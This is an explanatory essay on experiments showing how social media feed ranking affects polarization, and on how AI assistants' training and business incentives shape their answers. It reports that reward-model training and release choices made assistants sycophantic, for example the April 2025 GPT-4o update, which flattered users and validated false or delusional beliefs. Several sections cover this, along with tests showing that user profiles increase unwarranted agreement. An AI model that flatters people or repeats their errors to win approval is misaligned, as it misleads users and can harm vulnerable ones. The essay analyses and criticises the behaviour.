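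These results are strong evidence that a few months with a different feed would not have undone American polarization. They are weaker evidence about how people's attitudes had formed, because most participants had already used Facebook for years. Nyhan and colleagues say their design cannot capture the effects of that earlier use. They also warn that adding like-minded posts, which they did not test for ethical reasons, might increase polarization more than removing them reduces it.

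### Moving only the hostile posts

A more precise experiment, reported in *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024), found an effect. It used a browser extension that rearranged people's feeds on X without the company's help. A language model checked each political post for eight features, such as hostility to the other party, opposition to cooperation and support for undemocratic practices, and a post with at least four counted as hostile. The 1,256 participants each spent ten days in the study in the summer of 2024, and the extension left their feeds unchanged for the first three.

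People whose hostile posts the extension pushed far down the feed became 2.1 degrees warmer towards the other party on a 100-degree scale. In a parallel experiment, people who saw extra hostile posts became 2.5 degrees colder. Piccardi and colleagues compare the size of each change to roughly three years of the long-term rise in American hostility between parties. The final survey came the day after the experiment ended, so it can't show how long the changes last. Both estimates are also uncertain, and the plausible range for the first runs from 0.15 to 4.1 degrees.

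This experiment found an effect when the Meta experiments found none, probably in part because it targeted hostile posts directly. The extension cut people's exposure to them by 91%, while Facebook's chronological feed swapped one mixture of good and bad posts for another. The participants also had more politics in their feeds. About a third of the posts they saw concerned politics or social issues, whereas political posts made up 7% of what the median American Facebook user saw in 2020.

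A 23% increase in exposure to hostile posts cooled people's feelings about as much as the 91% reduction warmed them. This fits the warning from Nyhan and colleagues that adding such posts may have a larger effect than removing them, but the estimates are uncertain enough that the pattern could be due to chance.

Political posts got more reactions than other posts, but hostile political posts got no more than moderate ones. Engagement ranking may therefore spread hostility partly by favouring political posts in general. Neither version of the feed significantly changed how often people reshared or liked posts, so a platform might be able to demote hostile posts without losing much activity.

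### Switching the ranked feed on and off

Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, tested what happens when people start using a ranked feed as well as when they stop. In the summer of 2023, X let users choose between a ranked feed, which was the default, and a chronological one. Among the 4,965 American users who completed the experiment, 76% had been using the ranked feed and 24% the chronological one. The researchers randomly assigned each participant to one of the feeds and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks.

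This created two experiments. Among people who began on the chronological feed, the researchers compared those who switched to the ranked feed with those who stayed. Among people who began on the ranked feed, they did the reverse. Positive numbers for political attitudes mean a move in a conservative direction:

| Outcome (effects in SD) | Ranked feed switched on | Ranked feed switched off |
|---|---|---|
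| Engagement with X | +0.14 | −0.06 |
| Index of all policy and news attitudes | +0.12 | +0.02 |
| Policy priorities | +0.11 | +0.04 |
| Belief that investigating Donald Trump was unacceptable | +0.08 | 0.00 |
| Pro-Kremlin views on the war in Ukraine | +0.12 | +0.01 |
| Partisanship and affective polarization | 0.00 | 0.00 |

Switching the ranked feed on significantly changed every outcome in the table except the last, while switching it off had no significant effect on any outcome. A small sample does not explain the lack of significant effects, because the switch-off comparison had 3,759 participants and the switch-on comparison had only 1,206.

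Of those who switched the ranked feed on, 25% called the Trump investigations unacceptable, compared with 20% of those who stayed on the chronological feed. Those who switched were also 7 percentage points less likely to view Ukraine's president positively. The changes seem to have occurred mainly among Republicans and independents, though the sample was too small to be sure.

The content of the feeds helps explain the direction of the effect. Some participants ran a browser extension that saved the first 100 posts in each feed. Conservative posts made up about 17% of the ranked feed and 15% of the chronological one, while the share of liberal posts was only one percentage point higher in the ranked feed. Ranking changed the mix of authors much more. Posts from news organizations fell from 27% of the chronological feed to 11% of the ranked one, and posts from political activists rose from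 22% to 27%.

### Why switching off did not undo switching on

People who started using the ranked feed also started following more conservative accounts, especially those of activists. Once someone follows an account, its posts appear in the chronological feed too. Gauthier and colleagues checked this by comparing chronological feeds at the end of the experiment. Posts by conservative accounts were 60% more common in the chronological feeds of people who had spent seven weeks on the ranked feed than in those of people who had never switched. (Only a few hundred participants supplied this information, so the figure is rough.)

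The asymmetry can be written as a sum. Let $r$ be the effect of the posts that ranking is currently adding to a feed, and $f$ the effect of the accounts a user has followed because of ranking. Then

$$\text{switching on}=r+f,\qquad \text{switching off}=-r$$

because the followed accounts stay when the ranking goes. If most of the effect comes from $f$, switching on will have a clear effect and switching off almost none, as in the experiment. Opinions can also outlast the posts that caused them. Someone whom an activist has persuaded does not automatically change back when the activist's posts disappear.

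The two groups differed, however. Those who began on the chronological feed had deliberately chosen it, and they were slightly older, better educated and more likely to use X for news. Adjusting for these differences did not change the result, but Gauthier and colleagues accept that an unmeasured trait, such as a desire for control, could explain part of the asymmetry. Many of those who chose the chronological feed had probably seen the ranked feed before rejecting it, since it was the default. The experiment may therefore differ a good deal from a first encounter with ranking.

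The direction of the effect may be specific to X in 2023, because Elon Musk had bought the company the previous year and an owner can change what a feed promotes. But Gauthier and colleagues cite research finding that Twitter's ranking favoured right-wing content before Musk took over.

If ranking influences which accounts people follow, and people keep following them after ranking is switched off, a switch-off test run after most people have adopted a product can miss a large part of its effect. The 2020 Meta experiments were tests of this kind, on people who had built their lists of friends, pages and groups while ranking was in use. A 2018 experiment paid people to leave Facebook altogether, which also removed the followed accounts, and it reduced political polarization. That comparison fits the explanation but does not prove it, because people who leave Facebook also lose everything else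 on it.

The same problem could affect research on AI assistants. If researchers pay current users to stop for a few months and find no change in their beliefs, the assistant may have had no effect. Or it may have changed which sources they trust, and they may have kept trusting those sources after they stopped using it.

### How much ranking explains

Milli and colleagues provide good evidence that Twitter's ranking made the posts people saw angrier and more hostile. The evidence that ranking changed opinions is more limited, because it comes from one platform over seven weeks and the effect was small. Researchers have found little sign that ordinary ranking, as opposed to deliberately adding hostile posts, makes individual users more partisan or more hostile to the other party.

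Critics of the ranking explanation can add that some of the harm did not require ranking. Twitter had a retweet button for about six years before it had a ranked feed, so outrage could already spread as each person who shared a post exposed a new group of followers to it. Critics also point out that users choose whom to follow and what to react to, and some think social media mostly revealed opinions people already held. Garcia (2023), in *Influence of Facebook algorithms on political polarization tested*, concluded that the Meta experiments exposed the limits of trying to reduce polarization by changing feeds.

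Those who blame ranking reply that such experiments cannot detect effects that also reach the comparison group, such as changes in what authors, politicians and newspapers write. The objection is sound, and the examples of authors adapting show that such effects do occur. The total effect could therefore be larger than the experiments suggest. But nobody has measured how much larger, so the objection doesn't show that ranking caused most of the damage to public debate.

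Narayanan argues that users and algorithms influence each other, so the blame can't be placed on just one of them. When a user comments angrily on a post, the software shows more posts like it, and people then write more of them. If this is right, it makes little sense to ask what percentage of the harm ranking alone caused. It is more useful to ask how much a different ranking formula would improve debate, and the experiment on hostile posts suggests that it would help somewhat.

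Nobody answering Pew's survey in 2004 could have predicted a reshare weight of 30, but respondents could have asked what a company that sold advertising would want from its users. When Facebook reintroduced ranking in 2009, eWeek's *Facebook Offers Real-Time, Highlight Reel News Feed for the Homepage* already explained that the aim was to increase engagement so that people would spend more time on the site and see more ads.

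## What AI assistants are trained and paid to do

The company behind an AI assistant has to decide which answers count as good, even though it has no feed to rank. It makes much of that decision during training, and its sources of income give it reasons to prefer some answers over others. If the training or the sources of income change, an assistant that corrects people today may flatter them next year, or the reverse.

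### How ratings become answers

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company trains ChatGPT's models. After its initial training on text, a model learns from examples of good answers. In the next stage, reinforcement learning, the model writes answers to a prompt. Software scores them and adjusts the model to make high-scoring answers more likely. The score combines several signals, such as whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it. The weights on these signals shape the assistant's behaviour, much as the weights on comments and reshares shaped Facebook's feed.

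People can't rate every answer that a model writes in training. Companies therefore collect a sample of human choices between pairs of answers and train a second model, the reward model, to predict them. In the most common method, it gives each answer a number $r$, chosen so that the probability of a rater preferring answer A to answer B is

$$P(A\text{ beats }B)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)}}$$

*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) analyzes what happens when an assistant learns to score well on such a model. In the paper's idealized version, training multiplies each answer's probability by $e^{\beta r}$, where $r$ is the answer's score, and rescales the results to add up to 100%. A larger $\beta$ means that training pushes harder towards high scores.

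Suppose a user wrongly believes that crime in their city has doubled. Before this stage of training, the model agrees 30% of the time and corrects the user 70% of the time. If raters prefer the agreeing answer in 60% of comparisons, each unit of $\beta$ multiplies the odds of agreement by 0.6/0.4, or 1.5:

$$\text{odds of agreeing}=\frac{0.3}{0.7}\times 1.5^{\beta}$$

The table shows how often the trained model agrees with the user's mistake (the numbers are invented):

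| How hard training pushes ($\beta$) | Raters prefer agreement 60% of the time | 52% of the time | 40% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no training) | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| 1 | 39% | 32% | 22% |
| 4 | 68% | 37% | 8% |
| 8 | 92% | 45% | 2% |

In the bottom row of the 60% column, raters chose the correction in four comparisons out of ten, but the assistant gives it to fewer than one user in ten. When raters lean towards the correction, the same training makes the assistant more honest. The result also depends on the model's knowledge. If the model had agreed only 1% of the time before this training, a $\beta$ of 4 and the 60% preference would raise that to just 5%.

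Shapira and colleagues tested the theory on real reward models. They took factual questions, added a user's mistaken guess or objection, and had a model write 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected them. The agreeing answers scored higher on average on roughly 30% to 40% of the prompts. When the researchers picked the highest-scoring of several answers, the model agreed more often on those prompts and less often on the rest, as the theory predicts. The reward models scored corrections higher on most prompts, but on many others training would have taught the assistant to repeat the user's error.

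### Whether raters prefer flattery

Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues at Meta looked for the bias in the human choices themselves. In *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026), they scored how far each answer in three collections of ratings agreed with the user. Their figures imply that when one answer agreed more than the other, raters chose it about 59% of the time in two of the collections and 52% in the third. These percentages are close to the ones in the example, but the user was often right, which gave raters a good reason to choose the more agreeable answer.

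The collections differed more when the user was wrong. On false claims about morality or relationships, people voting on the public website Chatbot Arena favoured the more agreeable answer by 23 percentage points. Anthropic asked paid workers to judge answers as if they had written the requests themselves, and these workers favoured the more agreeable answer by 3 points. In a five-country collection designed to capture diverse values, raters slightly favoured the less agreeable answer.

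Shapira and colleagues had suggested a reason to expect something like this. Someone who rates answers to their own question may believe a mistake it contains, and will then prefer the answer that repeats it. They offer this as a conjecture, and the three collections differ in many other ways. If it is right, a chatbot's thumbs-up ratings are especially biased, because everyone who gives one is judging a reply to their own message.

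Companies can also use an AI model as the rater, with written instructions on what to reward. This avoids human vanity, but the instructions can still reward sycophancy. Bhattacharjee and colleagues asked a Claude model to write grading instructions for values such as supportiveness and empathy, without mentioning sycophancy. The instructions for "social harmony" rewarded answers that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". The researchers then trained a small Llama model on each of 20 such sets of instructions. On average, the trained models agreed inappropriately 39.9% of the time, compared with 36.9% for models trained to do the opposite. The researchers had chosen values that seemed likely to cause trouble, and randomly chosen values had mixed effects, so the study doesn't show how often companies make this mistake.

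### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI began releasing a new version of GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, on 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week. Users soon complained that it praised them too much. When one user jokingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, it replied that the idea "has potential", according to *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a *New York Times* investigation based on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. OpenAI later acknowledged that the update had also validated people's doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

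Late on Sunday OpenAI changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives with every conversation. On Monday it began restoring an earlier version of the model, which took about a day.

OpenAI first explained, in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. On 2 May it added that the update had combined several changes that each looked like an improvement, including one that added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as an extra reward signal. Together the changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. ChatGPT's memory of past conversations had also made the flattery worse in some cases.

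OpenAI had tested the update before releasing it:

| Check before release | Result |
|---|---|
| Automated tests of ability and behaviour | Generally good |
| Trial with a small share of users | Users preferred it and were more likely to come back daily |
| Hands-on testing by OpenAI's own experts | Some felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off |
| A test for sycophancy | The release process did not include one |

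The detail about daily return visits comes from four employees who spoke to Hill and Valentino-DeVries. OpenAI wrote only that users liked the model and that such trials track usage. The accounts also differ on how clear the warning was. OpenAI wrote that its testers had not explicitly flagged sycophancy, while three employees told the *Times* that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had set up a chat channel to discuss it. In both accounts, OpenAI released the model because the trial had gone well.

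OpenAI started with many candidate versions, narrowed them to a handful, and released the one that did best with users. Shapira and colleagues proved that choosing the highest scorer among several answers amplifies any trait that tends to accompany a high score, and the same logic applies to choosing among models. If flattery brings people back, a company that repeatedly releases the version with the most return visits will make its assistant more flattering, even if nobody there wants it to be.

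In Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment, people enjoyed the more sycophantic chatbot less than the ordinary one. OpenAI's trial, which used a live product, is evidence for the opposite, but the public reaction makes it harder to interpret. Perhaps people enjoy each flattering reply until they notice the pattern, or until others point it out.

The rollback did not remove all of the flattery. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that "the last couple of" updates had made ChatGPT too sycophantic, and Hill and Valentino-DeVries point out that these included the March version OpenAI had just restored. The company did not want to go back further because it would have lost improvements in maths, science and coding. The March version, which was less sycophantic than the withdrawn update, remained the default for months.

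### After the rollback

OpenAI promised to test for sycophancy before each release, to treat bad behaviour as a reason to stop a launch even when user trials look good, and to let volunteers try some versions early. GPT-5, which became the default in August 2025, validated users less and pushed back against delusional thinking. Psychiatrists at Stanford and the non-profit Common Sense Media found that it recognised mental health problems better than GPT-4o, but still missed harmful patterns that developed over a long conversation.

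Some users called the new model cold. By mid-October Altman had announced that the company had mitigated the serious mental health issues, and users could choose a "friendly" personality. That month Nick Turley, who ran ChatGPT, declared a "Code Orange" over competition and told employees that the safer version wasn't connecting with users. His message linked to a memo whose goals included raising daily users by 5% before the end of the year.

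OpenAI set 13 February 2026 as the date for retiring GPT-4o from ChatGPT. Only 0.1% of users still chose it every day, but they protested, partly because they found its successor's personality cold (Fortune, 2026). The complaints of April 2025 had pushed OpenAI towards a franker assistant, but later complaints pushed it towards a warmer one.

### Memory and companionship

Matthews's case for convergence assumes that few users give an assistant much personal context. Memory features supply it automatically.

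Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested whether 14 models from five companies agree more when they have information about the user. They wrote 3,298 messages from invented users, each designed to draw unwarranted agreement, and sent them with and without a one-paragraph profile of the user. The profile raised the models' rate of inappropriate agreement by 7 percentage points on average, with increases ranging from 0.3 points for Claude Opus 4.6 to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. A profile of somebody else made little difference.

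The profile mattered less when a long conversation separated it from the message. The rate was then 2.4 points above normal if the conversation was about maths, science and coding, and 3.5 points above if it was the user's own chat history. Personal conversation also had a small effect without any profile, even when it came from a different user.

In 2025 OpenAI had no evidence that memory broadly increased sycophancy. The Meta experiment provides some evidence that it does, although an assistant's real memories of a user are patchier than a profile written for a test. An assistant that brought people's views closer together when it had no information about them might therefore do so less once it has a lot.

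Companion products, which people use as friends or partners, give companies a stronger reason to please users. Replika, an early example, ran on OpenAI's technology in 2020, and many of its users fell in love with their chatbots. When Replika began charging for erotic messages, distressed users wrote that they needed their companions to manage depression. OpenAI and Replika stopped working together, and in 2021 OpenAI banned developers from using its models for adult content. In 2025 OpenAI announced that it would let adults have erotic conversations with ChatGPT.

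Return visits can be a sign that a search tool is useful, but they are harder to interpret when people use a chatbot for companionship, because the users who return most may be the ones it serves worst. OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology surveyed more than 4,000 ChatGPT users and followed 981 other people for a month. On average, the heaviest users had the worst mental and social outcomes. This doesn't show that heavy use caused those outcomes, since lonely people may use chatbots more. Nothing in the *Times* account of the research indicates that it covered users' factual or political beliefs.

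### Who pays

OpenAI earns money from subscriptions, business customers, developers who pay per use of its models, and advertisers. In January 2026, it announced that ads would appear in the free version of ChatGPT and in Go, its $8-a-month plan, but not in the more expensive plans (*Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT*). By late October, ads had reached 89 countries and over 100,000 advertisers had used them, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries*.

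OpenAI's advertising income has grown quickly. Brady and Finkel put it at an annual rate of just over $100 million six weeks after the ads launched. EconoTimes' *Sarah Friar Says ChatGPT Ads Reached $3 Billion Annualized Run Rate* (2026) reports an annual rate of $2 billion before the holiday shopping season and $3 billion just after Cyber Monday. The higher rate may not last, and it is less than a tenth of the $35 billion in total revenue OpenAI projected for 2026.

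Ad revenue of $3 billion a year comes to $2.50 for each of ChatGPT's 1.2 billion weekly users, whereas a Go subscriber pays $96 a year. (The average among people who see ads must be higher, because some users pay for an ad-free plan and others live where there are no ads.) So OpenAI currently earns far more by persuading a free user to subscribe than by showing that user ads. But it could also earn much more from ads by finding more advertisers, targeting ads better or getting people to use ChatGPT more. The last of these is the most likely to change ChatGPT's answers.

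The political commentator Hanania, writing for UnHerd (2026), argues that the market will reward accuracy. He writes that people pay for AI models because they want to know how the world is, and that most will choose the most useful model over one that shares their politics. He compares a partisan assistant to Mammoth Nation, a right-wing alternative to Amazon that failed to attract even Republicans, who wanted quick delivery. Business customers strengthen his case, because a programmer whose assistant approves faulty code finds out when the program crashes and can switch to a rival.

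Hanania also thinks there is little demand for an assistant advertised as telling people what they want to hear. That is probably true, but a company can sell such an assistant without advertising it that way. In Rathje and colleagues' experiments, people regarded the sycophantic chatbot as unbiased, so they could pay for flattery while believing they were paying for accuracy. Demand for good work does not guarantee frank conversation either. When OpenAI kept its March 2025 version for the sake of maths and coding, its customers got a model that was better at programming but also flattered them.

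Brady and Finkel expect advertising to make assistants more flattering, and they object that Facebook also assured people that its feed simply showed what was relevant to them. They think assistants will change through many small design choices that keep people coming back, since people seldom come back to be challenged. Digiday reports that OpenAI's Fidji Simo, who signed the January announcement, previously led the launch of ads in Facebook's News Feed. Her experience means that OpenAI knows how such a business works, but we can't infer from it whether she will run this one the same way.

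OpenAI's published principles address part of the objection. The company promises that ads will not influence answers, that it will keep conversations private from advertisers, and that it does not optimize for time spent in ChatGPT. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Keeps ChatGPT Ads Outside Its Answer Generation System* (2026) explains that a separate system chooses the ads, although it reads the conversation to do so. When OpenAI announced the ad test, it also ruled out ads near topics such as health and politics. If that rule holds, an argument about immigration earns OpenAI no advertising money directly, but it may earn some indirectly if a user who enjoys the argument returns the next day to ask about running shoes and sees an ad.

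The promise about time spent does not cover return visits. OpenAI's spokesperson told the *Times* that the company pays attention to return visits because they show that ChatGPT is useful. They are a better measure than time, since a quick, correct answer also brings people back, but the sycophantic version of April 2025 did well on this measure too. OpenAI has also had user targets. It had aimed for 1 billion weekly users by the end of 2025, according to *OpenAI's ChatGPT about to reach 1B weekly users* (Hess, 2026), and passed that number in the summer of 2026.

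Optimists can also defend advertising. Sarah Friar, OpenAI's finance chief, argued that the company's mission is for the benefit of humanity, "not for the benefit of humanity who can pay" (Bloomberg, *OpenAI CFO Defends Ads in ChatGPT as ‘Strong Business Model’*, 2026). If assistants do correct false beliefs, a free one with ads may do more good than a better one that only subscribers can use. In March 2026 OpenAI reported that ads had not affected its measures of consumer trust, but the ads had launched only weeks earlier, and a flattering assistant might also score well on such measures.

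Its rivals have somewhat different incentives. Google told advertisers it planned to bring ads to Gemini in 2026, according to Brady and Finkel. Meta uses people's conversations with its assistant to target ads on its other platforms, so it benefits whenever users reveal more about themselves, even if no ad appears in the chat.

A company that depends on both subscribers and advertisers could also make its assistant flatter subscribers and free users to different degrees. Retraining a model for free users would be expensive, but the company could instead give the same model a different system prompt for each group. The emergency fix of April 2025 shows that rewriting the system prompt can change an assistant's manner overnight.

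### Rules, tests and lawsuits

OpenAI publishes a Model Spec that sets out how its models should behave. The spec already discouraged sycophancy when the company released the April 2025 update, but the release process did not include a test for it. Anthropic had built such a test in 2022.

Tests published in 2026 show that companies' models differ widely in how often they flatter users. Without any user profile, the 14 models in the Meta experiment agreed inappropriately with between 0.18% and 47.88% of the messages, and some of the Claude models were close to zero. The researchers wrote the messages to elicit such agreement, so everyday rates should be lower. An AI model graded the responses and matched the majority verdict of human graders on 92% of a sample. The range is too wide for grading errors to explain, so a company can build a capable assistant that rarely flatters, at least on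 a test like this one.

The models agreed inappropriately 14% of the time when the invented user seemed open to disagreement and 34% of the time when the user seemed closed to it, a difference the average doesn't show. They were therefore less likely to correct users who seemed to resist correction, which is a problem for the hope that patient assistants will persuade people who distrust experts.

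There is less evidence about change over time. GPT-5 improved on GPT-4o, but Conlon and Schwardmann found no steady trend in sycophancy across 54 models. The Meta experiment tested older and newer models together, and some companies have released new models since.

Lawsuits give companies another reason to change. By November 2025 OpenAI faced five wrongful-death suits, and the *Times* had found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. One suit came from the parents of Adam Raine, a teenager who died by suicide after months of conversations with it. OpenAI replied in court that ChatGPT had directed him more than 100 times to crisis resources and trusted people, PolitiFact reports. According to Tech Policy Press, Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026 and eight other states sued in October, alleging that it had misled the public about ChatGPT's safety,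 particularly for children.

Matthews hopes that lawsuits will curb sycophancy. This is plausible for the worst cases, where a lawyer can point to a victim and a transcript. It is much less plausible for mild political flattery, because someone whose assistant slightly overstates the case for tariffs has no injury to sue over. Legal pressure may therefore make delusions rarer without changing the average user's beliefs much.

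### How retuning would affect each forecast

Optimistic forecasts are the most vulnerable to product changes. The GPT-4o episode shows that a company can change an assistant's behaviour for hundreds of millions of people in two days. It is somewhat reassuring that users noticed and OpenAI reversed the change within a week. Facebook users couldn't see how heavily the site weighted comments, but it was easy to see that GPT-4o was praising bad ideas, such as a soggy cereal cafe. Subtler flattery is harder to spot, and OpenAI left some of it in place.

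One flaw that pessimists cite may already be gone. Much of their evidence concerns GPT-4o, and some newer models hardly flatter at all on the Meta test. But their argument about incentives does not depend on any one model, and it can be tested. If advertising income keeps growing while sycophancy falls in the free versions of the same products, the comparison with social media will look much weaker.

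An engagement-driven assistant would matter less to the sceptics' forecast than it first appears. It would talk to people more often, but it would also agree with them more, and agreeing with people does not change their minds. Sceptics could still expect average opinion to move little, even if people on each side became more certain of what they already thought.

Several signs would show which way a product is moving:

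| What to watch | Tuning for engagement | Tuning for accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Release decisions | A version goes out because users return more, despite testers' objections | The company holds back a version that users liked |
| Free and paid plans | Free users get more agreement with the same false claim | Both groups get the same correction |
| Memory | Factual answers change when the assistant knows the user's views | Only tone and examples change |
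| Advertising | Ads spread to political and health conversations | The limits of January 2026 remain |
| Published figures | Mainly numbers of users and visits | Sycophancy scores for every release, on the same test |

Outsiders can check some of these without a company's help. Meta's researchers have released their code, so anyone could send the same messages to free and paid accounts after each update, with memory on and off. Only the companies can supply other figures. In 2025 OpenAI estimated that 0.07% of users, or about 560,000 people, showed possible signs of psychosis or mania in their conversations. Repeating this measurement after every major release would show much more clearly than a single estimate whether the product is getting better or worse.

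## What changes when most people use the same medium

Even if a company tested every user after every release, it would miss how an AI assistant affects people who don't use it. A large audience gives politicians, journalists, advertisers and propagandists reasons to change what they do, and those changes affect users and non-users alike.

Politicians have more reason to use a platform when many voters are on it. *3G Internet and Confidence in Government* (Guriev, Melnikov and Zhuravskaya, 2020) describes two who took advantage of widely used platforms. Klaus Iohannis, the "Facebook President", won in Romania in 2014 on a promise to fight corruption. Jair Bolsonaro won in Brazil in 2018 after a campaign that spread false stories widely on WhatsApp. Digital advertising in the 2020 American presidential race cost an estimated $1.6 billion, according to *The effects of Facebook and Instagram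 on the 2020 election* (Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2024). Journalists reported what politicians posted, so people without an account heard about it too.

Organized manipulation also pays better with a larger audience. Suppose a network of fake accounts costs $100,000 to run and changes the vote of one user in 10,000. With a million users, each changed vote costs $1,000, but with 200 million it costs $5. (These numbers are invented. A real operation would need more accounts to reach more people, but some costs, such as finding messages that work, stay the same.)

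A medium becomes harder to leave once everyone else has joined. *Product market traps in social media* (Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which more than 1,000 American college students put a price on four weeks without TikTok or Instagram. They knew their answers could lead to a real offer, so they had a reason to be honest.

| Four weeks without the app | TikTok | Instagram |
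|---|---|---|
| Payment the average user wants for leaving alone | $55 | $47 |
| Payment wanted if the researchers also ask other participants to leave | $39 | $37 |
| Amount the average user would pay for all participants at their university to leave | $24 | $6 |
| The same amount, averaged over users and non-users | $43 | $9 |

Bursztyn and colleagues infer that early adopters usually benefit from a platform because they join before there is much pressure to do so. As it grows, more people join for fear of missing out, even though they would prefer that it didn't exist. Most of the first users would therefore say in a survey that they were satisfied. Their experiment covered only students and measured how much they valued the apps, not what they believed.

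AI assistants probably create less pressure of this kind, because people can get an answer from ChatGPT whether or not their friends use it. But a student might still feel unable to stop using an assistant if classmates were getting better marks with one.

### Removing one user or connecting a region

Allcott and colleagues recruited 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users before the 2020 American election. They paid 27% to leave the platform for six weeks and the rest to leave for one week. The longer absence had effects close to zero on polarization, turnout and belief in the election's legitimacy, and the estimates were precise. Leaving Facebook seems to have reduced people's knowledge of general news and may also have reduced their belief in false stories.

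The experiment is good evidence of how the platforms affected individual users in those weeks. But like the other Meta experiments of 2020, it could not show what would happen if many people left at once. Allcott and colleagues warn that a mass departure could also change how people get information and what the media cover. Gentzkow adds, in SIEPR's *Facebook went away. Political divides didn't budge*, that the platforms may have contributed to polarization earlier.

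Studies of a technology's rollout come closer to measuring the effects of widespread use, because many people in a community get access at around the same time. Guriev and colleagues used surveys of 840,537 people in 116 countries from 2008 to 2017, when 3G was spreading from region to region. 3G networks were the first mobile networks that let people browse freely and share video. The researchers compared how survey answers changed in regions that gained coverage with how they changed elsewhere. If confidence in the government fell from 51% to 46% in a newly connected region, and from 51% to 48% in an unconnected one, they would attribute two points of the fall to 3G.

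Guriev and colleagues found no sign that trust fell before 3G arrived, as it would have if phone companies had built first in places where trust was already falling. A comparison based on lightning confirmed their results. Frequent lightning makes networks more expensive to run and slows their spread, regardless of politics.

In an average region, 39% of people gained access over the decade, which lowered the share with confidence in the national government by 2.5 percentage points from a mean of 51%. If the effect grew in proportion to coverage, connecting everyone would lower that share by about 6 points.

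Some of this loss of trust probably made people's views of government more accurate. Real corruption scandals raised perceived corruption more in regions with 3G. In the least corrupt countries, such as Denmark and Switzerland, approval of the government rose. But better information does not explain all the political effects. In Europe, a decade of 3G expansion cut the governing party's vote by 4.7 percentage points. It raised the vote for right-wing populists by 4.6 points and for left-wing populists by 3.6, but not for other opposition parties.

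We can't conclude from the contrast with the deactivation experiment that scale made the difference. Guriev and colleagues measured approval of governments around the world, while Allcott and colleagues looked mainly at other political attitudes in one country. 3G also gave people access to much more than social media. Rollout studies also miss changes that reach the whole country, such as a new style of politics.

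A rollout study can also go out of date. Research that Guriev and colleagues cite suggests that broadband in Germany, Britain and Italy at first drew people away from politics and towards entertainment, without helping any party much. After 2008, as social media spread, broadband contributed to the rise of Italy's populist Five Star Movement. Someone who studied broadband in 2006, even among millions of users, would not have found this effect.

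### One source for everybody

Shared mistakes can make a majority less accurate even when every individual becomes more accurate. This happened in the earlier example of 101 people who are each independently right 60% of the time. Suppose their assistant is right 90% of the time instead of 70%, and each person copies its answer with probability $f$ and otherwise decides alone.

| Chance that each person copies | Accuracy of the average person | Accuracy of the majority |
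|---|---|---|
| 0% | 60% | 98% |
| 10% | 63% | 98% |
| 25% | 68% | 92% |
| 50% | 75% | 90% |
| 100% | 90% | 90% |

A study of individual users would show only the improvement in the middle column. Most of the majority's loss occurs by the time a quarter of people copy.

Dietrich and Spiekermann, in *Jury Theorems*, give a general limit on copying. When the source is wrong, a person gets the right answer only by deciding alone and judging correctly. If independent judgement is right with probability $p$, this happens with probability $(1-f)p$. A very large crowd can outvote the source's mistake only if that probability is above one half, which means

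$$f<1-\frac{1}{2p}$$

With $p=0.6$, the limit is one in six. With $p=0.9$ it is 44%, so a better-informed public can tolerate much more copying.

People usually don't make independent mistakes, even if they never speak to each other. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) explains that they still share evidence, concepts and circumstances, and that a misleading piece of evidence can fool many of them at once. This weakens the case against a shared source, which depends heavily on the assumption that people's mistakes would otherwise be independent.

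Suppose the evidence is sound on three quarters of questions, and each person is right 70% of the time on those. On the rest, the evidence is misleading and each person is right 30% of the time. The average person is still right 60% of the time overall, but the majority is right only about 75% of the time, because it is wrong on nearly all the misleading questions. If everyone adopts the assistant, the majority's accuracy rises to 90%.

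Universal use therefore improves the majority's answer only if the assistant is more accurate than the public's existing collective judgement. On political questions, that judgement is probably right much less than 98% of the time, because millions of people already relied on the same newspapers and rumours before assistants existed.

The example also requires a question with a correct answer and a group that acts on the majority view. Someone deciding whether to get vaccinated acts on their own belief, so a more accurate assistant helps them whatever the majority thinks. But independent judgement also helps people notice mistakes. When most people in an independent crowd are wrong, usually nearly half are right and can argue with the others, whereas there may be nobody to object if everyone has copied the same wrong answer.

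### Several assistants with the same mistakes

People could recover some independence by using different assistants. If three assistants were each right 90% of the time and made independent mistakes, the majority answer would be right about 97% of the time.

But their mistakes overlap. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* compared forecasts by three companies' models on 568 questions and found an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors, whereas human forecasters' errors typically have a correlation of 0.1 to 0.3. Some overlap is unavoidable, since an unlikely event surprises every sensible forecaster in the same direction. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found a lower correlation, 0.21, among ten models that were acting as judges. Even so, the ten provided only about as much information as 3.5 independent judges, which matches a standard formula for $n$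 judges with an average correlation of $\rho$:

$$n_{\text{effective}}=\frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

By the same formula, the three forecasting models would be worth about 1.2 independent ones.

In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a multiple-choice question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time. A vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4%, but a user would not have known which one to believe. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that errors overlap more among accurate models and among models from the same developer. Competition between companies may therefore add less variety than you would expect from the number of products.

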